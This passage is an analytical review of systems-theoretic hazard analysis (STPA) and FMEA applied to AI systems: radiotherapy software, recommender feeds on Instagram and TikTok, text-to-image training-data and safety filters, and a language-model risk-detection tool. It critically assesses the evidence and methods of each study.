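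Rismani and colleagues' description of the reward model as the insulin controller's control algorithm is also questionable. After training, the learned policy chooses the dose, and the reward matters only because it shaped that policy. An analyst should examine both, since a good reward function can still produce a policy that doses badly in unusual situations.

Rismani and colleagues claim four advantages for PHASE. It lets analysts:

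- examine the whole system rather than the model or data alone;
- include social factors and harms;
- trace each harm to the people who can prevent it;
- monitor new hazards as the system changes.

The sepsis case supports the first claim reasonably well, because it connects a choice of input variables to a missed diagnosis in hospital. It also supports the claim about tracing responsibility, because the lead author had to establish whether clinicians were free to ignore the alarm before drawing the diagram, and this affects who is responsible when the alarm is wrong. The claim about social factors is true in that PHASE has a place for them, but what the analyst records there depends on whom they talk to.

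Little evidence supports the claim about monitoring. An analyst can update a control diagram when a model changes, but Rismani and colleagues didn't follow either medical system in use to find out whether updating it catches new hazards.

The researchers assessed their own method. The lead author conducted the analyses, and the co-authors reviewed them. No separate team analysed the same systems with another method. Four graduate students tried an early draft of the guideline, and their feedback made its language clearer. The paper doesn't report how many hazards the students found, how long they took or whether they agreed with each other. The pilot therefore doesn't show that newcomers can produce a good analysis, though it may show that students can follow the instructions.

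### Radiotherapy and a year of real treatments

Radiotherapy, where hospitals already use hazard analysis, provides the closest thing to a check on STPA's predictions for clinical AI. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* includes six studies that used STPA.

In 2022, Massachusetts General Hospital installed Ethos, a machine that adapts radiation treatment to the patient's anatomy at each session. It takes a new scan, AI software outlines the organs, and the system calculates a new plan while the patient lies on the couch. Staff review the results before treatment. In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) identified 119 control actions and 496 unsafe control actions in this process. They judged that existing checks would catch 257 of these and discussed ways to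 reduce the risk from the other 239.

Most of the UCAs involved people using the system rather than the system failing. The most common causes were accidental omissions, rushing and poor training. The hospital responded by training and credentialing staff, holding a short team meeting before each adaptive treatment, and having a second physicist review the treatment afterwards.

Foote and colleagues report that the hospital has since delivered more than 600 adaptive treatment sessions without anyone observing a UCA that wasn't on their list. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the same team wrote the list and judged the result. The team also kept updating the analysis during the first year of treatments, so some entries may have come from experience rather than prediction.

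The list is also very broad. It has 496 UCAs, about as many as the 476 combinations produced by applying the four UCA types to 119 actions. The team worded one type as an action provided "incorrectly", so nearly any mistake at a listed step counts as predicted.

Olberg, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) report in *Commissioning a standalone adaptive radiotherapy linac in a multi‐vendor environment* that staff at the same hospital several times entered ordinary treatment plans as adaptive ones, though no patient received an incorrect plan. The names of the adaptive templates began with "ART", which put them first in an alphabetical list, and staff selected them by accident. Removing the templates and later renaming them solved the problem. A UCA such as "the planner enters the prescription incorrectly" would cover this error, but the analysis would also need a loss scenario about the order of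 the list to show that the templates should be renamed.

A hospital in Würzburg, Germany, tested its predictions more carefully, although it used FMEA rather than STPA. Its staff predicted 122 failure modes before starting adaptive treatment on the same type of machine. They then recorded every irregularity for a year, including errors they caught in time. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) reports 126 irregularities, 66 of them in adaptive treatments. The most common, recorded 24 times, was that the software didn't outline the treatment target well enough.

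The team had anticipated many of the problems but not all. In one unexpected case, a target that had barely fitted into the treatment field no longer fitted after the patient moved slightly or the anatomy changed, and the machine couldn't extend the field during the session. FMEA missed several problems in Würzburg and STPA apparently missed none in Boston, but the two results are hard to compare. Wegener and colleagues published a log and said what they had missed, while Foote and colleagues didn't publish a comparison between their list and the hospital's safety reports, and their broad entries are easier to match.

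A fairer test would give the original list of UCAs and loss scenarios, along with a set of real incidents, to reviewers who hadn't written the list. The incidents could come from *Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training*, which draws on 41 incidents with Ethos that two institutions collected in 2024. The reviewers would count an incident as predicted only if the list described its cause well enough for the hospital to have prevented it.

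Even a successful test would cover only what a hospital can observe. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026) worked with a hospital team to analyse a machine that follows a tumour's movement during treatment. They found 108 UCAs and 595 possible causes, from which they selected 61 for further analysis, partly by asking staff how interesting each one was. They treated the vendor's algorithms as black boxes because the hospital could change only the settings. Staff at a hospital that bought the sepsis alarm could likewise decide when physicians must act on an alarm, but they would need the developer's help to find out whether the model depends on signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

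## Recommender feeds: when the controlled process is a person

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or articles each user sees next. Like the insulin controller, it acts without anyone approving each decision. But it changes what people think, want and feel, rather than a glucose level that a sensor can measure. Liu and Dean (2022) used STAMP's view of control in *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* to explain why this makes feeds hard to design safely.

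Their short workshop paper focuses on a single loop, in which an algorithm recommends something and a user reacts. It isn't a full STPA and has no list of losses or unsafe control actions (UCAs).

### A car autopilot and a reading feed

Liu and Dean use Leveson's four conditions for control: goal, action, model and observability. They stress that the goal must include safety constraints as well as an objective. In much of reinforcement learning, developers specify only the objective, as a reward function.

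They then compare a car autopilot with "Up-Next", a feed that picks the next article for a reader.

| Condition | Car autopilot | Up-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach the destination efficiently without breaking traffic laws | Get the reader to click without, for example, making them more depressed |
| Action | Steering and braking have a clear effect on the car's path | An article's effect is hard to define, especially if the reader has other sources |
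| Model | Physics, refined with data from past driving | A black-box prediction of what the reader will do |
| Observability | Sensors that engineers choose and place | Mostly clicks and reading or watch time |

Driving software can also miss hazards. Cruise's, for instance, didn't detect the pedestrian under the car. Engineers can add a sensor there, but no sensor detects when an Up-Next reader has become depressed. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure depression, but Liu and Dean consider them too imprecise for an engineering analysis.

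A feed can measure watch time, which is its objective, but not whether it is meeting its safety constraint of not harming the viewer. Suppose two people each watch ten sad videos to the end, and one feels less alone afterwards while the other feels worse. The feed records the same watch time for both and shows each of them another sad video. Its predictions of what they will watch are already accurate, and improving them won't help the second person.

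It is also unclear what the process model should contain. Liu and Dean ask whether it should include only what a person wants at the moment, or also their mood and long-term goals. Until someone decides, nobody can check how good the system's estimate of the person is.

### Three failures explained afterwards

Liu and Dean apply the four conditions to three well-known failures. In 2018, Facebook began ranking posts by a metric called Meaningful Social Interactions, which gave priority to posts with long comments. The company presented this as a way to make conversations healthier, but the Wall Street Journal found internal reports that it had made them more toxic and divisive.

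Liu and Dean attribute this to the process model, because Facebook didn't anticipate how people would respond. They think it's plausible that long comments had little to do with anger while Facebook was developing the metric, and that the connection grew after launch. Publishers adapted too, and BuzzFeed's chief executive described in an email a "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A test on posts from before the change couldn't have shown any of this, because nobody had responded to the new ranking yet.

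The second failure was a lack of feedback. The YouTube Kids app showed some violent and sexual videos, and its moderators mainly reviewed videos that viewers had flagged. Young children may not realise that a video is disturbing or know how to react, so they keep watching, and nobody flags it until an adult steps in. As with the spam folder that nobody opens, a lack of complaints was little evidence that the content was suitable. YouTube later switched to creators it had approved in advance.

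The third was a flawed goal. Researchers found that Facebook's delivery of job and housing ads was biased by race and gender. US law forbids such discrimination, but the system was designed to show ads to the people most likely to click. Liu and Dean left the bidding between advertisers, which also contributed to the bias, out of their analysis.

All three failures were already public, so these explanations don't show that the four conditions would have helped anyone predict them. A failure can also fit more than one category. Facebook's metric could equally count as a flawed goal, because long comments were a poor proxy for healthy conversation, just as less drug diversion can be a poor proxy for fewer overdose deaths. Liu and Dean call the analysis preliminary.

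### Mental-health advice on Instagram

Two master's students at Delft University of Technology went further and applied all four steps of STPA to real feeds. Both worked from outside the platforms, using published material and interviews with users rather than the platforms' data or staff. Roel Dobbe, who worked on the sepsis and insulin cases with Rismani and colleagues, supervised both theses.

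Zanon Brenck (2025), in *Mitigating Mental Health Misinformation on Instagram*, studied young adults in Brazil. The analysis has one loss, a decline in users' mental well-being after they repeatedly see misleading or distressing posts about mental health. It has three hazards:

- People diagnose or treat themselves on the basis of unverified posts (H-1).
- The algorithm favours posts that get a lot of engagement, whether or not they are accurate (H-2).
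- Financial incentives weaken moderation, so harmful posts stay online (H-3).

Under the *STPA Handbook*, H-2 and H-3 would be causes rather than hazards. This causes a problem in the third step, where UCA-6 is that the algorithm prioritises content by engagement, including misinformation. UCA-6 has no context and nearly repeats H-2, so linking the two adds nothing.

Instagram's management is at the top of the control structure. Below it, moderators and developers direct two algorithms, one that filters posts and one that decides who sees the rest. Users appear both as people who post and as people who read. A wider diagram adds Brazilian public bodies. Before the analyst writes any UCAs, this diagram already shows that no direct line of control or feedback connects Instagram with the health authorities.

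In UCA-13, the platform doesn't filter harmful misinformation out of feeds. In its loss scenario, the filter looks for keywords and for patterns from posts that moderators flagged earlier, but new posts get past it with euphemisms and emojis. Mental-health experts and fact-checkers don't give it timely updates. This scenario is more useful than the one for UCA-6 because an engineer could act on it, for example by arranging for clinicians to report new slang.

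### What ten interviews changed

Zanon Brenck then interviewed ten Brazilians aged 20 to 33. They discussed fictional characters in situations based on the loss scenarios, so they didn't have to remember what they had seen online.

The interviews changed H-2. Participants worried less about popular posts than about echo chambers, in which the feed keeps showing a person more of what they already watch. The person then stops believing anyone who disagrees. One participant described someone so immersed in a belief that questions from a relative or a professional no longer had any effect. In the revised H-2, the algorithm reinforces a personalised echo chamber and so increases exposure to misleading content. Instagram could address the old hazard by giving popular posts less priority, but that would not stop the feed from showing a person obscure posts that match their fears.

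Participants rarely mentioned moderation, though it is a major topic in the research literature, and the final analysis concentrates on H-2. But users mostly can't see how moderation works, so the few mentions don't show that it matters less.

The safety constraint for H-2 changed too. The first version barred the algorithm from promoting content unless reliable health sources had verified it. The new version requires the algorithm to periodically introduce contrasting or diverse content. This is easier to implement, but it no longer covers accuracy, so a feed that alternated between two false cures for anxiety would satisfy it.

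Accuracy returns in the four recommendations:

| Recommendation | How it would work | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Echo chamber breaker | A second algorithm detects a repetitive feed and adds posts from verified health institutions | People in an echo chamber may distrust those institutions |
| Trigger warnings | Posts about mental health carry a warning and encourage users to seek professional help | The supporting research is about labels on misinformation |
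| Verified institutions | Instagram gives trustworthy health institutions a verified status | It doesn't change how often the algorithm shows their posts |
| User-controlled filter | Users can choose to see only validated health content | The people most at risk may never switch it on |

The first recommendation came from a participant who suggested that if, say, 80% of what someone views is about anxiety, one in every five videos should come from a competent institution. This is specific enough to implement, but no evidence supports either number. Zanon Brenck acknowledges that nobody has validated the recommendations in practice, and that exposure to other views may not be enough for people who have learned to distrust outsiders.

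The interviews also uncovered a problem on the creators' side of the feed. A doctor who posts health information said her social media team had told her to simplify it to get more engagement, and had considered her academic credentials irrelevant. Better filtering wouldn't change this, because the incentive to get engagement affects what people post before any filtering happens.

Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues have since built an algorithm similar to the echo chamber breaker (*First, do no harm*, 2026). It pushes risky items down a user's feed and therapeutic ones up, depending on how vulnerable the user currently is. It blocked harmful recommendations during crises in simulations, but these used a dataset of film ratings with risk labels from language models. A real feed would first have to recognise that a user was in crisis, and Liu and Dean mainly argue that clicks and watch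 time aren't enough for that.

### One more video about anxiety

The revised hazard allows a more precise UCA than UCA-6: the algorithm recommends a video promising to cure anxiety when most of the user's recent videos have made similar promises (H-2).

In one loss scenario, a student who has panic attacks sees a video claiming that a breathing exercise can replace treatment. She is frightened and watches to the end. The algorithm's process model now records her as interested, so the algorithm recommends a similar video, and she watches that too. She could correct the model with the "not interested" button, but she believes the videos and has no reason to press it. A few weeks later she cancels an appointment with a psychiatrist, and the algorithm gets no feedback about the cancellation.

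A click-prediction test compares what the model expected a user to do with what the user did. Suppose the model gave each of ten such videos an 80% chance that the student would finish it, and she finished eight. The model would look very well calibrated. (These numbers, and the ones below, are invented.)

An offline ranking test uses old records to check whether an algorithm puts the items that people engaged with at the top. Suppose the record contains ten videos and the student finished four of them, all promising cures. An algorithm that puts those four first scores 4 out of 4. A second algorithm replaces one of them with a video from a public hospital, which she had skipped, and scores 3 out of 4. Developers who relied on this score would choose the first algorithm. The test doesn't reveal the hazard, and it counts the safeguard as an error.

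The old records also show only how the student responded to the feed she had. She might have watched the hospital's video if it had come before the first false cure.

Developers could improve the ranking test by labelling the videos for accuracy and counting how many misleading ones reach the top four, which would measure exposure. Finding out whether that exposure leaves people worse off requires following real users. Zanon Brenck suggests giving one group the usual personalised feed and another a more varied one, then comparing their engagement and emotional responses. Outsiders can test a live feed with simulated accounts, as *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) did for TikTok's mental-health recommendations, but this measures only what the feed shows, not how it affects users' moods.

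### Harm that builds up slowly

Tran (2025) had even more difficulty defining a hazard in the second thesis, *Understanding unreflective habit formation on TikTok as a system safety problem*, which concerns habits that people form without noticing or choosing them. Tran interviewed 12 female university students in Hue, Vietnam, and identified three losses: time, the ability to concentrate, and "identity rigidification", in which repeated exposure to similar content fixes a person's preferences and values. The interviews best support the loss of time. One student set screen-time limits but bypassed them when she was absorbed in the app. The evidence for the other two losses comes largely from earlier literature.

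Engineers can define and measure a minimum separation between aircraft, but nobody knows how many short videos it takes to damage someone's concentration. Tran points out that one or two sessions may do no harm, but damage starts at some later session and may eventually become too severe to undo easily. No visible event marks either point. Experts could set a threshold and treat crossing it as the accident, but Tran didn't have the means to justify one.

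Instead, Tran defined the hazard as a user opening TikTok without reflecting when they are bored, tired, stressed or have nothing to do. Defining it as an event at a particular time makes the analysis possible, but the hazard still depends on a mental state. TikTok can tell from its records that someone opened the app at 11 p.m., but not whether they thought about it first.

Zanon Brenck's revised H-2 is easier to measure, because a platform can count similar posts in a feed, but it doesn't specify how many are too many. *Auditing recommender systems*, from the organisation interface, offers another way to make a harm such as lower "mental well-being" testable. The auditor specifies who is affected, how, and by which part of the platform, for example a young adult in a personal crisis whose timeline shows them excessive content about self-harm. This specification is much like the context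 in a UCA, but someone still has to decide what "excessive" means.

In Tran's control diagram, developers control the app and its recommender, which influence users. The controlled processes are users' habits and attention, which strengthen each other. People open TikTok out of habit and stay longer than they intended. The longer they stay, the more data TikTok has for personalising the feed, which gives them more reason to come back. A second diagram covers the Vietnamese government and TikTok's safety teams. Tran worked out those teams' roles partly from job adverts, which indicates how little outsiders can see.

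The analysis lists 17 unsafe control actions (UCAs). In UCA 8, the app lets users bypass their own screen-time alarms. In another, the recommender keeps matching content to a user's preferences when the session has already been too long, but "too long" again has no threshold. In the last two, the development team relies on engagement metrics when choosing data and features. Tran considers these two the root causes of the other 15 and traces them to leaders whose advertising and shopping revenue depends on engagement.

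Tran found no UCAs in which an action comes too early or too late, although a notification at two in the morning seems an obvious example. Tran also set aside the loss scenarios about inadequate feedback, reasoning that they mostly concern malfunctions and that TikTok's features work as intended. But in STAMP, a loss can occur without a malfunction, and feedback is a large part of this problem. In Tran's diagram, the developers learn how long people stay but not how they feel afterwards. One of Tran's recommendations would address this by requiring measures of user wellness, such as a fall in the number of people using the app at night.

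### Can a person be a controlled process?

Liu and Dean acknowledge that the language of control is not a perfect fit for people, who have agency and free will. They use it to connect the subject with safety engineering, and say they aren't endorsing "mind control" as possible or desirable. They treat the algorithm as the controller to examine its design. They add that one could also treat the user as the controller and the algorithm as the controlled process, which would bring out problems with the user's experience and ability to correct the system.

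The word "control" is defensible here, since an arrow in an STPA diagram doesn't mean that anyone will obey. The harder problem is that a controller keeps a process within limits, so someone has to choose the limits for a person's mood or beliefs. A platform could satisfy a constraint against making users sad by hiding bad news from them.

Both theses partly avoid this. Zanon Brenck defines the controlled process as the flow and visibility of misinformation, and treats users as controllers who like, share and report posts. Tran also treats users as controllers, but their habits and attention are the processes that the other controllers try to influence.

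Whether the user is treated as the controlled process or the controller affects how the screen-time alarm is justified. Tran's constraint for UCA 8 is that the app must not let users bypass the alarm. This looks paternalistic if the user is the controlled process, because the app restrains users for their own good. If the user is the controller, the limit is the user's own command, and an app that allows a bypass fails to carry it out. Tran similarly argues that users who set a limit have committed themselves and that TikTok undermines that commitment. If the alarm enforces a limit users chose, neither TikTok nor the government has to decide how much screen time is too much.

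But dismissing the alarm is also a command from the user, so the app has two conflicting commands from the same person. One possible compromise is to let people change their limit at any time but apply the change only from the next day.

### Regulators and the platforms' own analyses

The European Commission has since raised similar concerns. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it objected in February 2026 to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, it also criticised the screen-time tools for being easy to dismiss, which is essentially Tran's UCA 8.

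In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* added a finding on the "rabbit hole effect", in which people who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more of them. This is close to Zanon Brenck's revised H-2, but it concerns a different platform and doesn't require the videos to contain misinformation. Both findings are preliminary, and TikTok called the first "categorically false".

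The theses predate these findings, but they weren't the first to identify the hazards. Dittmer notes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026) that the November finding closely resembles research by Amnesty International. According to *Beyond Algorethics* (2025), Amnesty reported in 2023 that TikTok quickly led users interested in mental health, particularly teenagers, into loops of content that romanticised self-harm.

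The EU law requires very large platforms to assess such risks themselves. The Commission concluded that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how its recommender's design could create or worsen them (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Platforms could use STPA for this assessment, but none appears to have published an STPA of its own recommender, though one could have gone unnoticed inside a longer risk report. A platform's own analysts could draw the control structure without relying on job adverts, and they could find out whether any information about users' well-being reaches the people who decide what the feed optimises.

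## Text-to-image generators: filters, data and artists

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers train it on huge collections of captioned web images, after filtering out the ones they don't want. Unlike a recommender feed, which chooses among existing posts, an image generator makes new pictures, but what it can draw still depends on which images and captions the developers kept.

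In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues at McGill University and Google Research applied both STPA and FMEA to a text-to-image generator that artists use in their work. The analysis later became the third case behind the PHASE guideline.

### Fifteen artists and eight developers

The researchers held three 90-minute workshops with 15 artists from six countries, who had all used image generators professionally. They also interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such models, and asked them not to reveal anything confidential. They took the data-processing steps from the public documentation for Parti, a Google image generator. The analysis therefore needed no detailed knowledge of a model, but it describes a typical product rather than a particular one.

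The study covers three stages: preparing the training data, combining the generator with other models, and an artist's use of the finished demo. The lead author did an STPA and an FMEA for each stage, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and three co-authors commented on them. None of the authors had ten years of experience in safety engineering, and they call the results illustrative and incomplete.

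All three STPAs start from the same six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The list reflects what the artists and developers said they valued. It leaves out two worries the paper mentions, that companies train generators on artists' work and that generators threaten artists' income. The data stage also begins after someone has chosen the source datasets, so the analysis does not cover whether the artists agreed to the use of their work.

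Later research makes this omission look more serious. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined a common filter that scores how well each caption fits its image and discards pairs below a threshold. The filter kept pictures from stock-photo sites and US and British news sites at much higher rates than average, and copyright may protect those pictures.

### Three control structures

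In data preparation, the company's responsible ML team, which handles ethical and legal concerns, sets requirements for the dataset. The product team designs filters to meet these requirements and chooses their thresholds, and the filters then sort the source data. The three hazards are a dataset with low-quality text-image pairs, one with harmful content, and one that isn't diverse.

At the integration stage, the generator sits between two filters. One blocks prompts that ask for adult content, and the other checks the finished images. The responsible ML team controls both filters, while the product team adjusts the generator. The hazards are an image that doesn't match the prompt, no image at all, and an unsafe image. This control structure has a gap because the product team doesn't see the output filter's results. If an update made the generator produce more nudity, the output filter would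 block more images and users would get fewer results, but the product team wouldn't know why.

For the last stage, the analysts imagined a filmmaker who uses the generator to make a storyboard for a client's video. The client gives the filmmaker requirements, the filmmaker gives the generator prompts, and the video carries a message to viewers. The hazards are that the filmmaker can't make a video, that the video doesn't meet the client's requirements, and that the video spreads false and harmful information.

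Rismani and colleagues say the STPA produced safety requirements but don't print any. The requirements in the last column below are suggestions, made by inverting their unsafe control actions (UCAs).

| Stage | UCA | Possible safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The responsible ML team provides the filtering requirements too late | The product team must not start filtering until it has the requirements |
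| Training data | The product team provides a filter for non-English data that removes so much that the dataset is too small | The team must measure what a filter removes before training on the rest |
| Integration | The responsible ML team doesn't finish new prompt filters in time for launch | The company must not launch until the team has tested the filters for this product |
| Integration | The responsible ML team provides filters that block most of the prompts users want | The team must test the filters on prompts that artists really write |
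| Use | The client provides the requirements later than expected | The client and filmmaker must agree on the audience and goals before work starts |
| Use | The filmmaker doesn't provide a prompt because the demo blocks it | The demo must explain a block and let the artist dispute it |

The entries for the last stage are the weakest. The UCA about the blocked prompt includes its own cause, which belongs in a loss scenario. The analysis also treats the finished video as a controller that can send viewers an unsafe "call to action". A video has no goal or process model, so the controller should be the filmmaker who decides to release it.

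The links to hazards contain mistakes too. The table for this stage has a column for a fourth hazard that the text never defines. It links the UCA about spreading misinformation to that column instead of the misinformation hazard, probably because the columns come from an earlier list. Even careful links depend on judgement. The 2023 analysis links a dataset without enough diversity to a loss of efficiency but not of creativity, while Rismani and colleagues do the reverse in the PHASE paper.

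### New words and an English filter

One of the filters described in Parti's documentation removes non-English text. The FMEA found that it could also remove English words that are new or that only some social groups use. The STPA found much the same problem.

"Brinjal" is the Indian English word for eggplant. If a filter classifies a caption containing the word as foreign, the dataset loses both the caption and the picture. A generator trained on what remains may fail to draw a brinjal when an artist asks for one. Rismani and colleagues point out that new words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from those groups could find the tool less useful and stop using it.

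As far as they knew, nobody had recognised the effect of such filters on lexical change, the way a language's vocabulary develops. But their account ends with artists being discouraged from using the tool. For a filter to change the language, people would have to replace their words with ones the generator accepts, and then keep using the replacements elsewhere. This could happen, but the paper has no evidence that it does.

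The part about social groups was also less new than they thought. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) had already shown that language identification software works worse on African American English than on text associated with white speakers. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that a different kind of filter, a list of banned words, removed 42% of the documents in African American English from a large text dataset but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Neither study was about image generators, but someone who knew them could have predicted the problem without STPA or FMEA.

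The claim is better supported for new words. *NEO-BENCH* (2024), which tests language models on recently coined words, still found no earlier studies of how such words degrade model performance.

Later research on text datasets supports the general concern. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Language. Even *AboutMe* (2024), which examined how ten filters affect different people's web pages, had to use an English filter to collect its own data and acknowledges that this probably lost some English pages.

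An English filter can also do harm when it works as intended. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained image-recognition models on two versions of a dataset, one with only the English-captioned images and the other with images from around the world, their captions translated into English. The second version raised accuracy from 43.8% to 49.5% on landmarks from 84 countries. It also narrowed the gap in recognising household objects between the richest and poorest homes from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points. But accuracy on ImageNet, a popular benchmark, fell from 70.4% to 68.2%, so a team that relied on ImageNet would have kept the filter.

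This is hard to find with the paper's FMEA, which lists removing non-English data as the filter's function, so doing it well isn't a failure. An STPA can treat using the filter as an unsafe control action even when the filter works. The published UCA about the non-English filter nearly does this, but its table links it only to low-quality data and marks the link to diversity as false. The PHASE paper partly corrects this by listing over-reliance on English content among the assumptions the STPA revealed.

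### A filter threshold and a launch date

A safety filter typically scores each prompt or image and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. In an invented example, a company tests its prompt filter on 10,000 prompts, 200 of them harmful. A low threshold blocks 180 of the harmful prompts but also 900 harmless ones, while a high threshold blocks only 120 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones. The test measures this trade-off, but the company still has to decide which threshold suits its product. A children's drawing app might need the low threshold, but artists who draw nudes would find that setting unusable.

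The FMEA lists "wrong filter thresholds are set" as a cause but doesn't trace what led to it, so the obvious response is to change the thresholds. The STPA also covers the people who choose them. In the PHASE paper's account of the case, Rismani and colleagues suggest that a filter could be badly designed because the responsible AI analyst doesn't have enough time to review the dataset and send safety requirements to the product manager before launch. The matching constraint is that the company must not launch until the analyst has approved the filters, so the schedule has to include time for the review.

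The paper's appendix adds other reasons for a bad filter:

- The responsible ML team has too many reviews at once and can't deliver the requirements on time.
- The product team doesn't explain who will use the product until late in the process, so the responsible ML team has to guess.
- Nobody updates an old threshold from another product, because it is unclear whose job that is or because nobody knows how to change it.

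These problems need different solutions. Hiring a second analyst would help with the backlog, but it wouldn't fix the product team's failure to tell the analysts that the users were artists.

The finding is plausible but hypothetical, since the paper doesn't describe a real launch where this happened. It is also fairly predictable. "Too late" is one of the four UCA types, so an analyst will come up with a late version of almost any action, and most people who have worked on software know that deadlines cause mistakes. Rismani and colleagues note that such problems rarely appear in the literature because companies keep their internal processes confidential, so employees may already have known about them. The analysis is still useful if it leads the company to make a specific person responsible for approving the filter and let that person delay the launch.

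Real datasets have since shown how much thresholds matter. DataComp, an academic benchmark for building image datasets, kept the 30% of pairs whose captions fitted their images best, a cut-off chosen for its results on standard tests. Hong and colleagues found that this filtering was more likely to exclude data relating to LGBTQ+ people and non-Western countries. An earlier filter, meant to remove sexually explicit images, left many of them in. Hong and colleagues also report that another researcher found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset built in a similar way, which was taken down in December 2023 as a result. These cases confirm the hazards of harmful content and poor diversity. They don't show that rushed analysts caused these problems, and DataComp had no product launch deadline.

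### The two methods side by side

Each method produced 47 entries in total, though the match is a coincidence and the entries aren't equivalent.

| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The steps of a process or the functions of each model | The six losses |
| Training data | 22 failure modes | 22 UCAs |
| Integration | 14 failure modes | 16 UCAs |
| Use | 11 failure modes | 9 UCAs |
| Reported only with this method | Slow image generation; Arabic written in Latin letters isn't filtered properly | Late requirements; the missing feedback from the output filter; unclear instructions from the client; an artist who gives up after a few prompts |
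| People and teams | Mostly appear as causes or safeguards | Are controllers with their own UCAs |
| Ranking | A risk priority number | None |

Both methods found blocked prompts, unsafe images, and filters that remove too much or too little. The FMEA was more specific about how a filter can malfunction because it went through the filters one at a time.

It also ranked the failures by multiplying three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Failing to filter out any sensitive data scored 10 × 4 × 2 = 80, while filtering out only some of it scored 9 × 7 × 5 = 315. The partial failure ranks higher because it is more likely and harder to detect. The scores are the lead author's estimates on scales from the car industry.

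STPA's main advantage was finding problems between people. The FMEA often lists "product team monitors user feedback" as the way to detect a bad prompt filter. STPA also covers the case where that feedback never arrives, as with the unopened spam folder. For example, an artist whose prompts keep getting blocked may switch to another tool without complaining.

But some of this advantage comes from how the analysts set up the comparison. They listed seven steps in the filmmaker's work but applied FMEA only to the middle three: entering prompts, generating images and selecting them. They left out the steps in which the filmmaker shares the storyboard with the client and responds to feedback. The STPA included the client, so it makes sense that only the STPA found problems with the client's instructions. An FMEA of all seven steps would probably have found some of them too. Similarly, an FMEA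 that listed "send the filtering requirements" as a step could have found that they might arrive late.

The same person did both analyses with the same interviews and workshops, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. Readers can't check how much the results overlap, because the published tables contain only 19 of the 47 UCAs and 9 of the 47 failure modes. The case shows how the two methods direct an analyst's attention, but it can't establish which finds more.

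The 2023 paper treats STPA and FMEA as complementary. It calls FMEA especially comprehensive for processes and suggests starting STPA earlier, since relationships between parts of a system are often harder to change than the parts themselves. The PHASE paper favours STPA, saying that it was more structured and took better account of how a company organises its work. Rismani and colleagues also say that the analyses created dialogue between separate teams, but this benefit is still speculative because the lead author did the analyses and the developers only gave interviews.

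### What testing the generator would show

A test of the image model could have found mismatched, low-quality and unsafe images if the testers tried the right prompts. Finding harmless prompts that were blocked requires a test of the prompt filter, because those prompts never reach the image model. Neither test would reveal that the requirements arrived late, that the product team never saw the output filter's results or that the client hadn't explained the job. Finding those problems requires talking to the people involved.

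The English-word problem needs both approaches. *DialectGen* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 image and video generators on pairs of prompts that differed in a single word, such as "eggplant" and "brinjal". Human raters judged how well each result matched the standard English prompt. With short prompts, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 did 39% worse when the prompt contained the dialect word. Its newer gpt-image-1 did 22% worse with short prompts and 9% worse with longer prompts that gave more context. Better models have reduced the problem but not eliminated it.

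The test doesn't show what causes the failures. Zhou and colleagues also counted words in LAION-2B, a large set of English captions. Indian English words with no other meaning each made up, on average, only 3% of the combined uses of the word and its standard equivalent. Filters may have removed some captions containing these words, but people may also have written few of them. To separate these effects, someone would have to compare the data before and after filtering. A filter that only screens for unfamiliar words can't explain other failures. DALL-E Mini didn't interpret "whip" as African American English for a car, but such a filter would let "whip" through because it is also a standard English word.

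One of the filmmaker's UCAs, entering a prompt with its words in the wrong order for the generator, now looks less important. When Zhou and colleagues applied grammatical features of African American English to 300 prompts, the scores of three generators fell by less than 2%. Dialect words lowered the same generators' scores by 23% to 31%.

Some products now also have a component that the 2023 control structure lacks. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 can use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the generator. Rewriting cut the drop for Singaporean English from 26% to 13% but increased it for African American English from 19% to 22%, according to an automatic measure of how well images match short prompts. An analyst updating the STPA would have to add the rewriter as a controller, with a UCA for rewriting a prompt based on an incorrect interpretation. The artist may not be able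 to correct the mistake without seeing the rewritten prompt.

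## Language-model deployments: text analysis, a calendar agent and AI company practice

Thresholds matter for text as well as for images. At the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space programmes, managers write weekly reports about their customers. The company developed a system that searches these reports for "enterprise risks", problems that affect several customers at once, such as a shortage of consumables at a launch base. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) applies STPA to this system. Crombie and Byrne worked for the company, so they were closer to their subject than most of the analysts in the earlier cases.

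### Bad news that never reaches the reviewers

The system uses two models. The first is XLNet, an open-source language model that the developers trained further on labelled weekly reports. It classifies each paragraph as positive or negative, and the system treats the negative ones as risks. The second model compares reports about different customers. When a risk is at least 65% similar to something in a report about another customer, the system sends it to a person for review.

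Crombie and Byrne started from four losses: customers' needs go unmet, someone compromises customer data, the company misses a real enterprise risk, or the system's costs take money from other technology. They identified 13 control structures, each a small loop that enforces a safety constraint.

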